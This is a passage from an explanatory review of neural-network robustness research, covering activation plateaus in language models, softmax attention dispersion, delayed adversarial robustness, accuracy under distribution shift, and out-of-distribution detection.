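In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) did this in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector of activations for each token. Every layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The final value of the residual stream at the last token of a prompt determines which token the model predicts next.

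The experiment uses two prompts of the same length. The researchers ran the model on both and recorded the vector at the last token after the first layer, which gave them two vectors, A and B. They then ran the model on the first prompt again, but replaced A with a blend of the two,

A + α(B − A),

and let the remaining layers process it as usual. They tried 50 evenly spaced values of α, from 0 (which gives A) to 1 (which gives B). For each value they measured d(α), the distance between the final vector and the one that A produces. Dividing by d(1) gives a curve that starts at 0 and ends at 1.

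For some pairs of prompts, the curve stayed almost flat near A, jumped, and was almost flat again near B. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions, and other researchers call them activation plateaus. If the model responded evenly to the change, the curve would be a straight line with a slope of 1. The average slope is also 1 when the curve jumps, but if nearly all of the rise happens within a tenth of the path, the slope there is about 10.

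To check how general this was, Janiak and colleagues tested two families of models, OLMo and Qwen2, on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. In both families, the steepest part of the curve was typically steeper in larger models. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, and the curves became sharper as the models trained on more text. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the OLMo model with 1 billion parameters than in the one with 7 billion.

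These curves could sharpen because more pairs of prompts have a boundary between them, or because the boundaries themselves become steeper. To see the boundaries, the researchers took a flat slice through the vectors of three prompts in the larger OLMo model. They coloured each point of the slice by how closely the model's output matched the output for each prompt. Early in training the colours blended, but later the slice divided into patches of solid colour with narrow borders. So the boundaries did become steeper, at least in this slice.

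#### Do the regions correspond to meanings?

Janiak and colleagues suggest that similar prompts lie in the same flat region and dissimilar prompts in different ones, but their evidence is thin. Using the smallest Qwen2 model, they compared three pairs of prompts they considered similar with three they considered dissimilar. In one similar pair, "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of" ends with either "mist" or "dust". In one dissimilar pair, "The house at the end of the street was" ends with either "very" or "in". The dissimilar pairs produced two plateaus with a jump between them. The similar pairs produced nearly straight lines, which the researchers interpret as meaning that both prompts lie in the same region.

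Some of the labels are debatable. Two prompts about a woman picking up the phone, one ending in "call her" and the other in "call him", are labelled dissimilar, although their meanings are close. The model predicts "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him", so the regions may follow its predictions more closely than the meaning of the text. A straight line is also weak evidence that two prompts share a region, since untrained models produce straight lines but have no stable regions.

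The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. In a workshop version, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (2024), they call the experiments preliminary and say only that the regions may correspond to semantic distinctions.

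They also think that stable regions are much larger than linear regions, because a path between two dissimilar prompts seemed to cross only one stable-region boundary. They would expect many units to switch on or off along such a path, though they did not count the switches.

### How layers build a plateau

A network can form a steep boundary without any steep layers, because the slopes of successive layers multiply. Suppose a vector lies 40% of the way from A to B, so the ratio of its distances from the two is 0.4 to 0.6, and each layer squares this ratio. The vector is 31% of the way to B after one layer, 16% after two, 4% after three and 0.2% after four. A vector that starts at 60% moves towards B in the same way. No layer in this example has a slope above 2, but after five layers the slope at the midpoint is 2⁵ = 32.

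Real plateaus also form gradually. In GPT-2 Large, an older language model with 36 layers, the curve becomes flatter at its ends and steeper in the middle as the blended vector passes through more layers. The curve's shape depends mostly on the number of layers between the blending and the measurement, although early layers have a somewhat stronger effect than late ones.

Each layer of such a model has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, attribute the effect mainly to the feedforward blocks, based on their own observations and the earlier experiments with GPT-2 Large. In those experiments, holding the outputs of the feedforward blocks constant along the path removed the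 plateaus completely, while doing the same for the attention blocks made little difference.

Plateaus don't seem to require layer normalisation. A version of GPT-2 Large without it has almost the same plateaus, but its developers adapted it from a model that used normalisation, so it might have inherited some of that model's structure.

The feedforward blocks also have their largest Jacobian norms at the boundary between two plateaus, and their units switch between active and inactive most densely there. Novak and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern between digits of different classes.

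### Plateaus in newer models

Janiak and colleagues had seen similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used a different test and found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. They rotated a token's vector by an increasing angle towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, instead of blending two prompts. Small rotations had little effect on the activations near the end of the model.

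They also used this test to find out which directions lead out of a plateau soonest. Some of their directions represented a concept. For gender, they took the average difference between the activations for prompts like "He ran home" and "She ran home". They compared pairs of these concept directions with mixtures of the two. If we scale the axes so that each direction on its own leaves the plateau at 1, their model of the boundary is

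|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ = 1.

With p = 2 the boundary is a circle, so a mixture leaves the plateau at the same size as a single concept. With a higher p the boundary bulges outwards, and a mixture has to be larger than a single concept to leave the plateau. The median p was 2.30 for pairs of concept directions and 2.02 for random directions. The difference appeared in all six models, but it is small. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture has to be only about 5% larger.

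The researchers looked for this difference because of a theory about how models store concepts. If a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, the concepts must overlap, and each active concept creates faint traces of others. To compute reliably, the model must suppress these traces and let strong signals through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider their result consistent with such error correction. They accept that plateaus could also come from a more general learned robustness, or from a mechanism that returns unusual activations to the range normal text produces.

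Finlayson and colleagues studied the region between the activation vectors of two pieces of real text, in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They drew a circle through both vectors and calculated how much several layers stretched each part of it. The layers stretched the circle little around either vector but strongly in a zone between them, which the researchers call a barrier.

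They then made artificial vectors with statistics similar to those of the real ones. Two artificial vectors generally lay in the same flat area, with no barrier between them. Barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones, scoring 0.938 to 0.996 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Most experiments on plateaus start from the activations of ordinary text and examine the space between or around them. A blended vector may be one no real text would produce, but it still lies between two familiar ones. The experiments do not test text unlike anything in the training data, which limits how far we can generalise from them. Since barriers were missing between artificial vectors, and plateaus were missing in untrained models, training may create this structure only where the activations of real text lie.

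Finlayson and colleagues found that many of the artificial vectors at first became shorter as they passed through later layers, while real vectors usually grow from layer to layer. After more layers, the artificial vectors grew at nearly the same rate as real ones. The researchers interpret this as the model moving them towards more natural parts of the space. If they are right, a model may process some strange activations as if they were familiar. This fallback would differ from the constant output that Kang and colleagues described.

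### Attention that loses its sharpness

Outside the training distribution, a network can also lose a sharp response it has learned. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that attention loses its sharpness when the number of items grows large enough. An attention head gives every item a score, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and outputs a weighted average. To find the largest number in a list, for example, it should put nearly all its weight on that number.

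Suppose the right item has a score 5 higher than all the others, which have equal scores. Its weight among n items is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1).

With 16 items this is 148.4 / 163.4, or 0.91. With 1,024 items it is only 0.13, although the lead is the same, because the tiny weights of the other items add up to most of the total.

The proof extends this to any set of scores between fixed limits m and M. The exponential of the top score is at most e^M, and the n exponentials in the softmax add up to at least n·e^m. So no weight can exceed e^(M−m)/n, which approaches zero as n grows. Veličković and colleagues show that a language model's finite vocabulary keeps the scores within fixed limits however long the input is, provided that all layers are continuous and each head attends to the whole input.

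They tested the effect by training a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. They then gave it larger sets, with values from the same distribution.

| Items | Weight on the top item with a lead of 5 (calculated) | Measured accuracy | Measured accuracy with adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 0.70 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
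| 256 | 0.37 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 0.13 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 0.03 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 0.01 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

Dispersion may explain only part of the drop in accuracy, because larger sets also make the task harder. With more values from the same range, the largest and second largest tend to be closer together.

The last column shows the effect of a partial remedy. Dividing all the scores by a temperature below 1 increases the leads. Halving the temperature would turn a lead of 5 into a lead of 10 and raise the top item's weight among 1,024 items from 0.13 to 0.96. But if the wrong item has the highest score, this gives that item even more weight. Veličković and colleagues therefore adjusted the temperature according to how spread out the weights were. The gains were small in this test, but the advantage was clearer on most of 30 algorithmic tasks when they finetuned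 the language model Gemma 2B with the adjustment.

The number of items it takes for attention to disperse varies a lot between heads, and the theorem doesn't specify it. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the difference between the highest and lowest scores in Gemma 2B averaged 5.7 but ranged from 2.3 to 14.8. A head with the average difference could put at most about 7% of its weight on one token, while a head with the largest difference could put more than 99% on one token, and could still put half its weight on one token among 2.6 million.

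### Changes during training

A fixed network's output can change abruptly from one input to the next, and its answer to a single input can change abruptly during training. The first can cause the second. If training moves a steep boundary past an input, the answer to that input can flip within a few steps, even though the weights change slowly. Suppose the output is tanh(100(x − c)) and each training step lowers c by 0.01. As c falls from 0.02 to −0.02, the output at x = 0 rises from −0.96 to 0.96 in four steps. If the output were tanh(x − c), the same four steps would raise it only from −0.02 to 0.02.

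In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) studied how the shape of the whole function changes during training. "Grokking" means that a network starts to do well on test data long after it has fitted its training data. Humayun and colleagues looked for a similar delay in adversarial robustness. They trained image classifiers in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples, and repeatedly tested them with adversarial attacks during training.

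An 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 began to resist adversarial attacks after about 10,000 training steps, when its test accuracy had already levelled off. After 200,000 steps, it was almost as accurate under attack as on normal test images. Humayun and colleagues call this delayed robustness. The rise was not sudden, since it took about 190,000 steps. They saw similar delays with handwritten digits, other image datasets, and a small language model trained on Shakespeare.

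#### Boundaries that move away from the data

To explain the delay, they measured how densely the boundaries between linear regions were packed around each data point. They placed a small frame of 50 points around an image, two along each of 25 perpendicular directions, and passed the frame through the network. In each layer they counted the units that were active for some of the points and inactive for others, because the boundary of such a unit cuts through the frame. The total over all layers is the local complexity.

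Local complexity usually fell at first, then rose until the network fitted its training data, and later fell again. Robustness appeared during the second fall. In digit classifiers, the researchers computed the linear regions exactly on a slice through three training images. The boundaries between regions had moved away from the images and collected near the decision boundary, where the function was also steepest. The classifiers were therefore broadly similar to the language models, with large flat areas around the data and a sharp transition between them.

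More layers, wider layers and more training data all made the change happen earlier. Random labels, which a network has to memorise, delayed it.

The word "always" in the title is too strong. When the networks used batch normalisation, a common component that rescales activations using the statistics of each training batch, delayed robustness came much later or did not occur. Humayun and colleagues argue that batch normalisation pulls the boundaries towards the data, and they left it out of their main experiments. Even without it, robustness rose and fell periodically in one digit classifier with unusually large initial weights.

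#### Was the late robustness real?

The attacks in the main experiments follow the gradient of the loss to find a harmful change. They can miss a harmful change if the gradient has become too small to follow. This is a particular concern late in training, when larger logits can make the probabilities almost flat around the data.

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, including one that does not use gradients. Robustness again rose late in several small networks, so weak attacks are unlikely to explain all of the effect. In Pythia, a family of language models, robustness to small changes in the token vectors began relatively earlier in training. The researchers suggest this is because Pythia has far more training data.

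They also propose a mechanism. During training, a few activations in many networks become orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The distance from a representation x to the boundary of a unit with weights w and bias b is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

One very large activation can move a representation away from the boundaries of many units at once, as long as its weight in those units is large enough. For example, a representation of (1, −0.5) is only 0.2 from the boundary of a unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8 and no bias. If the first activation grows to 100, the distance becomes 59.6.

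To test this, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest activations to zero and counted how many predictions stayed the same under attack. In the Shakespeare model, zeroing the four largest reduced the share from 59% to 2%, while zeroing four random ones reduced it only to 57%. Local complexity nearly quadrupled when they zeroed the largest ones. But the model's accuracy without an attack also fell, from 63% to 26%. The large activations clearly matter to the model, but a specific effect on robustness is hard to separate from general damage.

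It remains unclear why the boundaries first collect around the data and only later move away. Humayun and colleagues say they do not fully understand it, and *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) says that developing a theory of how linear regions change during training is a significant open challenge, even for shallow networks.

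## Does good test accuracy predict behaviour on other inputs?

In the experiments on delayed robustness, test accuracy levelled off long before the networks began to resist attacks. Two networks with the same test accuracy can therefore behave very differently on other inputs. Developers still choose between networks mainly by test accuracy, because it is easy to measure. How well it predicts behaviour on other inputs depends on whether those inputs are labelled images from a new source, images altered by an attacker, or images with no correct label.

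### Accuracy on the line

For many changes of distribution, a model's test accuracy almost perfectly predicts its accuracy on the new distribution. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. They plotted each model's accuracy on data from a changed distribution against its accuracy on unseen data from its training distribution.

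The points fall close to a straight line when both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, so the step from 98% to 99% is about as long as the step from 50% to 60%. In the table, R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

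| Training data | Changed data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A newly collected version, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | A newly collected version, ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
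| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Models usually lose accuracy under these shifts, but by a predictable amount. When Miller and colleagues changed a CIFAR-10 model's size, regularisation or training time, or trained it on as little as 1% of the data, its accuracies on the original and shifted test data still followed the same linear relationship.

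They offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each input x has a label y of +1 or −1 and is normally distributed around yμ with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier answers with the sign of θ·x, so its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). The shift replaces μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and replaces σ with γσ. The probit of the new accuracy is

(α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

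In 100,000 dimensions, the last factor is typically about 1/√100,000, or 0.003, so the second term is close to zero and the relationship is nearly a line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy drops to 91.9%, and one with 84.1% drops to 75.8%.

The same model suggests that the linear trend should break down when the added noise isn't proportional to each feature's own spread. Suppose one classifier uses a feature with a mean of ±0.2 and a spread of 0.1, while another uses a feature with a mean of ±2 and a spread of 1. Both are right 97.7% of the time. Adding noise with a spread of 0.5 to every feature cuts the first classifier's accuracy to 65% but the second's only to 96%. If the noise on each feature matched that feature's spread, both would fall to 92%. Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where the linear fit had an R² of 0.44 with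 equal noise on every pixel and 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

### Where the line breaks

The clearest exception in their experiments was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used for detecting tumours. Its changed data come from a hospital that is not in the training set. Among models with 95% test accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

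Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found on the same data that higher test accuracy can go with lower accuracy under shift (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*). They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten epochs (passes through the data). Within nearly every network, the classifiers with higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals did worse at the new one. The differences in test accuracy were small, but the pattern became obvious when the researchers added a penalty that pushed classifiers to rely on different features.

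A reversal like this can happen when a feature predicts the right answer in the training data but misleads on other data. Suppose an animal's shape gives the right answer for 90% of both training and new photographs, while the background gives it for 95% of the training photographs but only 5% of the new ones. A classifier that switches from shape to background gains five percentage points of test accuracy but loses 85 points on the new photographs.

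Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such cases because of their choice of models. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar test accuracy but very different accuracy under shift. They also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets. On two of these, a collection of research papers from different years and a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, the epoch with the best test accuracy clearly did not have the best accuracy under shift.

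Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training labels, together with irrelevant "nuisance" features, can also make the correlation between test accuracy and accuracy under shift negative. They also prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error under shift.

### Averages that hide a reversal

Accuracy on a shifted benchmark can rise with test accuracy overall even if models with higher test accuracy do worse on many of its images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such images with an algorithm. It selects a subset of the shifted data on which accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with test accuracy. They chose the subsets using one group of models and checked them with another.

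Their strongest example is a set of 71,433 chest X-rays, which models trained on data from other hospitals had to classify as normal or abnormal. Over the full set, the correlation between test accuracy and accuracy under shift was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the total, it was −0.60. Models that improved overall got worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. For wildlife photographs from a new location, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images, about 16% of the total. In a collection of sketches, only about 6% of the images showed a clear reversal.

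An algorithm that searches for negative correlations will find some by chance, so its results need to be checked on separate models. On the X-rays, the reversal held even when the two groups of models came from different architecture families, though its strength changed. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets. It was near zero on the images that models misclassified most often, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal.

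However, a correlation of −0.60 doesn't measure how much accuracy changes. If a better model lost only one point on 77% of the images and gained ten on the rest, its average accuracy would rise by 1.5 points. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversals to spurious correlations, features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere, though they can't name the feature for most of their datasets.

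Distance from the training data did not identify these subsets either. Accuracy on the images farthest from the training images in CLIP's feature space often still correlated positively with test accuracy. The problem seems to depend on which features still predict the label, and one feature can mislead a model even when the image is otherwise quite familiar.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and argues that benchmarks where accuracy on shifted data rises with test accuracy are unsuitable for testing whether a model avoids spurious correlations, because they lack shifts that make those correlations harmful. If so, the many high R² values reflect the choice of benchmarks as much as the models. They are still strong evidence that test accuracy predicts accuracy under shifts like those in the benchmarks, such as a newly collected version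 of the same test set.

The line also concerns only which answer a model ranks first. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compares checkpoints saved while training one model. It uses perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the correct answers. On familiar data, perplexity fell as performance rose (correlation −0.94). On OOD data, the checkpoint with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities. Some later checkpoints kept their predictive power but became more confident, so their mistakes raised perplexity more.

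### Predicting accuracy from altered copies

Test accuracy needs labelled data from the training distribution. In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) tried to predict a model's accuracy on a new distribution from its answers to unlabelled inputs. They made ten altered copies of each input, for example by changing an image's colours or replacing words in a review, and measured the fraction of copies that got the most common answer. If a classifier labels eight copies of a photograph "cat" and two "dog", the photograph scores 0.8. The average score over the new data is the model's "manifold smoothness", so called because the copies are meant to stay close to realistic data.

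The study evaluated 3,222 models on over 100 pairs of training and test domains. The domains covered small images, Amazon reviews in different product categories, and pairs of sentences for which a model must decide whether one follows from the other. The study predicted accuracy from the score using a straight line fitted to models trained on other domains.

| Task and model | R² of predicted accuracy | R² of the better confidence-based method |
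|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.892 | 0.629 |
| Review ratings, RoBERTa | 0.972 | 0.863 |
| Review ratings, convolutional networks | 0.662 | 0.530 |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | 0.944 | 0.718 |
| Sentence pairs, convolutional networks | 0.577 | 0.382 |

RoBERTa is a pretrained language model. The table gives the most successful type of alteration for each task, and the results depend heavily on that choice. For images, a mix of standard alterations called RandAugment ordered about 87% of model pairs correctly on average, while erasing random patches gave an R² of only 0.303. Ng and colleagues suggest that images with erased patches don't represent the range of realistic images well. But they had to see the results to know this, and a developer without labels could not have checked.

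The straight-line fit has a similar limitation, since it needs labelled data from the test domain to measure other models' accuracy there. Ranking models doesn't require these labels. The score also can't detect a model that is consistently wrong. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything scores a perfect 1, as does one that identifies every cow by the grass around it, if the alterations don't change the grass. The researchers avoided classifiers that give the same answer to everything by keeping only models that had fitted their training data.

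On clinical notes, which were unlike any of the training text, the score was a poor predictor for convolutional networks, with an R² of 0.213 at best, though for RoBERTa the R² still reached 0.739. The score may have worked elsewhere partly because of how the team varied the models. They had to add random errors to the training labels to get a wide enough range of accuracies, and such errors can make a model both less accurate and more erratic.

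*ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting accuracy under distribution shift, reports that current methods fail when groups within the data carry strong spurious correlations, but not when the groups are simply different object classes.

### When an attacker chooses the change

In Miller and colleagues' model, the shift Δ is random, so it rarely lines up with the direction θ that a classifier uses. In 100,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically 0.003. An attacker who knows θ can choose Δ to point in the opposite direction, which makes the cosine −1. Test accuracy alone then no longer determines accuracy under the shift.

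In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a distribution on which a classifier must give up some accuracy on ordinary inputs to be accurate on adversarially perturbed ones, and vice versa. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Another d features are weak, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

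Suppose p = 95%, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time, more often than the strong feature x₁. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 can't reverse the sign of x₁, so a classifier that uses only x₁ stays at 95% accuracy under the attack.

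No classifier can have both advantages. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of ordinary inputs. The strong feature disagrees with the label on 5% of inputs, so even if all the classifier's errors fall in that group, it gets at most a fifth of the group wrong. It therefore follows the weak features at least 80% of the time when they conflict with the strong one.

The attack puts the other 95% of inputs in this same situation, except that the strong feature is now right. The classifier gets at most 20% of them right, which gives 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. On the remaining 5%, every feature now points to the wrong label, so the classifier can be right only if it also errs on ordinary inputs where all the features agree. Reaching 19% already uses all the errors that its ordinary accuracy allows, and distributing them differently only lowers the total. In general, an ordinary accuracy of 1 − δ limits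 accuracy under attack to δp/(1 − p).

More training data would not help, because the limit follows from the distribution itself. The limit is relevant to photographs only if they resemble this distribution.

#### Are real images like this?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes are well separated. In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least about 0.21 at some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031. A classifier could therefore give every image within 0.1 of a CIFAR-10 image that image's label, and it would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on the CIFAR-10 images. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from training methods and isn't inherent in such data.

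The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a finite sample from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. Two random draws from that distribution typically differ by more than 5 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, far more than the attacker's 0.06. The sample therefore looks well separated, even though the trade-off holds for new inputs. To rule out the trade-off, we would need to know that the classes are separated throughout the distribution. That is plausible for clear photographs of cats and cars, since such small alterations rarely change what people see in them, but distances within a dataset can't establish it.

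Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not be able to find it. The sum of bumps described in the work on the law of robustness fits every training label smoothly and is stable around the training images, but it is useless on new ones.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, explain part of the disagreement by separating attacks that keep an image realistic from attacks that don't. They used generative models to approximate the set of realistic images, then searched within it for changes that cause misclassification, such as slanting a handwritten letter or thickening its strokes. The changed image could have come from the training distribution, so a mistake on it is an ordinary test error found by deliberate search. Networks with lower test error also resisted these attacks better. Standard attacks, which change pixels freely,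 mostly produce images outside the realistic set, and resistance to them did not necessarily rise or fall with test accuracy.

The distinction is useful, but it depends on how well the generative model captures realistic images. If a generative model trained on letters omits an unusual handwriting style, the search will never find mistakes on that style.

More recent results are compatible with both sides. In the experiments on delayed robustness, resistance to attack grew late in training without any loss of test accuracy, so robustness and accuracy don't always conflict. Training directly on adversarial images still lowers the test accuracy of a standard ImageNet network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, and most of those less accurate than the ordinary version (76.19%) had been trained adversarially. The comparison can't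 show whether the drop comes from the data, the training method or the limited size of the network.

### Recognising unfamiliar images

Static has no correct label, so the best a network can do is flag it as unfamiliar. Researchers measure this by giving every image a familiarity score, such as the network's confidence. They calculate how often a random familiar image scores higher than a random OOD one. This share, called the AUROC, is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect detection.

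For a while, more accurate classifiers also seemed to be better at recognising images of classes they had not been trained on. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found this in *Open-Set Recognition*, and Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) found the same for confidence scores across many pretrained networks. But the networks in these studies differed in architecture and size as well as accuracy, and the studies used few detection methods.

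Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 networks that had the same architecture and training images and differed only in training method. They tested each network with 21 detection methods on eight sets of OOD images, which ranged from unfamiliar animals to handwritten digits and simulated sensor failures. Among networks no more accurate than the ordinarily trained one, detection improved with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Among the more accurate networks, the correlation was −0.082, and over all 56 it was 0.04, which is close to zero.

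The positive part is hard to interpret because it comes mostly from adversarially trained networks. In the negative part, methods that push accuracy above the ordinary level, such as training on blends of two images, tend to compress a network's features and narrow the range of its highest logits, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. This most affects detectors that rely on those logits, while some that use statistics from many layers hardly change. The particular pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in detection, more than either did alone.

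Accuracy can also correlate positively with confidence-based OOD detection simply because networks tend to be more confident about images they classify correctly. Across the 56 networks, a correctly classified image had higher confidence than an OOD image 90.7% of the time, compared with 67.7% for a misclassified image. If both figures stay fixed while accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the overall AUROC rises from 83.8% to 86.1%, although the network's response to OOD images is unchanged. This effect can't be the whole explanation, because Krumpl and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they analysed correct and incorrect images separately.

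Classifiers can also be accurate on images that a detector marks as unfamiliar. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested classifiers on two collections of radar images. The detector marked most images in one set as outliers, but the classifiers remained highly accurate on that set. On another set, the model with the most outliers had the highest accuracy.

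### The inductive-bias argument

A network's response to static may seem bound to be evidence about its test accuracy. Many functions fit the same training set, and the architecture and training method determine which one training picks. Their tendency to favour some functions over others is called the inductive bias. If one such bias shapes the function everywhere, and inputs far from the training data reveal it because no data hide it there, then behaviour on those inputs should be evidence about generalisation.

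A single training process determines how a network behaves on both test inputs and other inputs, so the two are connected, at least in a weak sense. Training can also bias a classifier towards spurious features, even on simple tasks. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analysed linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on tasks easy enough to solve without a spurious feature. They found that the classifiers still used the feature, and attributed this to two kinds of imbalance that the spurious correlation creates in the data, one geometric and one statistical.

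But besides a common origin, the argument requires that the same preferences matter both for images between two photographs of cats and for static, and often they do not. Giving Aguilar and colleagues' network sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x almost eliminated its error outside the training range and made no difference inside it. Layer normalisation made a large difference to predictions for unusually large proteins and almost none for those of familiar size. The bump construction shows that a network's behaviour far from the training data can in principle change without affecting its behaviour near that data, and in these two cases ordinary design choices changed the former with little or no effect on the latter.

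An inductive bias can also leave undetermined how a network behaves away from its training data. Teney and colleagues' ten tissue classifiers had the same architecture, training data and training method, and similar test accuracy, but their accuracy at the new hospital depended on the random seed.

#### What far-off outputs reveal

The claim that far-off inputs reveal the bias is only partly right. Under the theorem's condition on its linear regions, a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% along almost every ray from the origin. This high confidence reveals a property of the architecture, but it doesn't help us tell good networks from bad ones. The theorem does not depend on the labels, so it covers a network trained on the true labels and also one trained on random labels, which does no better than chance on test images.

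Some other features of a network's outputs far from its training data have little to do with generalisation. For example, confidence on noise depends partly on the scale of the logits and, when predictions fall back towards the optimal constant solution, partly on the class proportions in the training set. Anyone comparing two networks by their confidence on noise would first have to correct for both.

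#### Changing one without the other

Networks with similar test accuracy can differ greatly in their confidence on noise. The most direct test of this is adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), which greatly lowered that confidence but hardly changed test error.

A defender of the argument could reply that ACET manipulates confidence on noise directly, and that this confidence might still track generalisation among networks that haven't been trained to be unsure about noise.

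The experiment by Krumpl and colleagues partly answers this, since none of their 56 networks was trained specifically for OOD detection. The overall correlation was still close to zero, and the rise and fall also appeared on the most remote images, such as handwritten digits. This evidence is indirect, because detection isn't the same as raw confidence on static. A narrower version of the argument could also still hold, because all 56 networks shared an architecture, which is a large part of the inductive bias. Earlier studies compared different architectures and found positive correlations, which might reflect a real common cause or just that larger networks tended to do better at both tasks.

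The argument works best when we can name the preference that is supposed to act in both places. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021), for example, reports that networks got worse at detecting OOD images as the correlation between a spurious feature and the labels in the training set grew stronger. At one level of correlation, a detector set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted 37% of ordinary OOD images and 74% of OOD images that contained the spurious feature. If a network mistakes a bald man for a familiar case because it has learned to use gender as a clue to hair colour, it will probably also misjudge people whose hair is unusual for their gender. Its failure on the OOD image is therefore evidence about its robustness to shift, but may not indicate poor test accuracy, because the clue works on the training distribution.

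## What information-bottleneck quantities measure

A network's outputs on inputs far from its training data turned out to be weak evidence about its test accuracy. Another line of research measures how much information each layer keeps about the input and about the correct label during training.

### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a random variable X is

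H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

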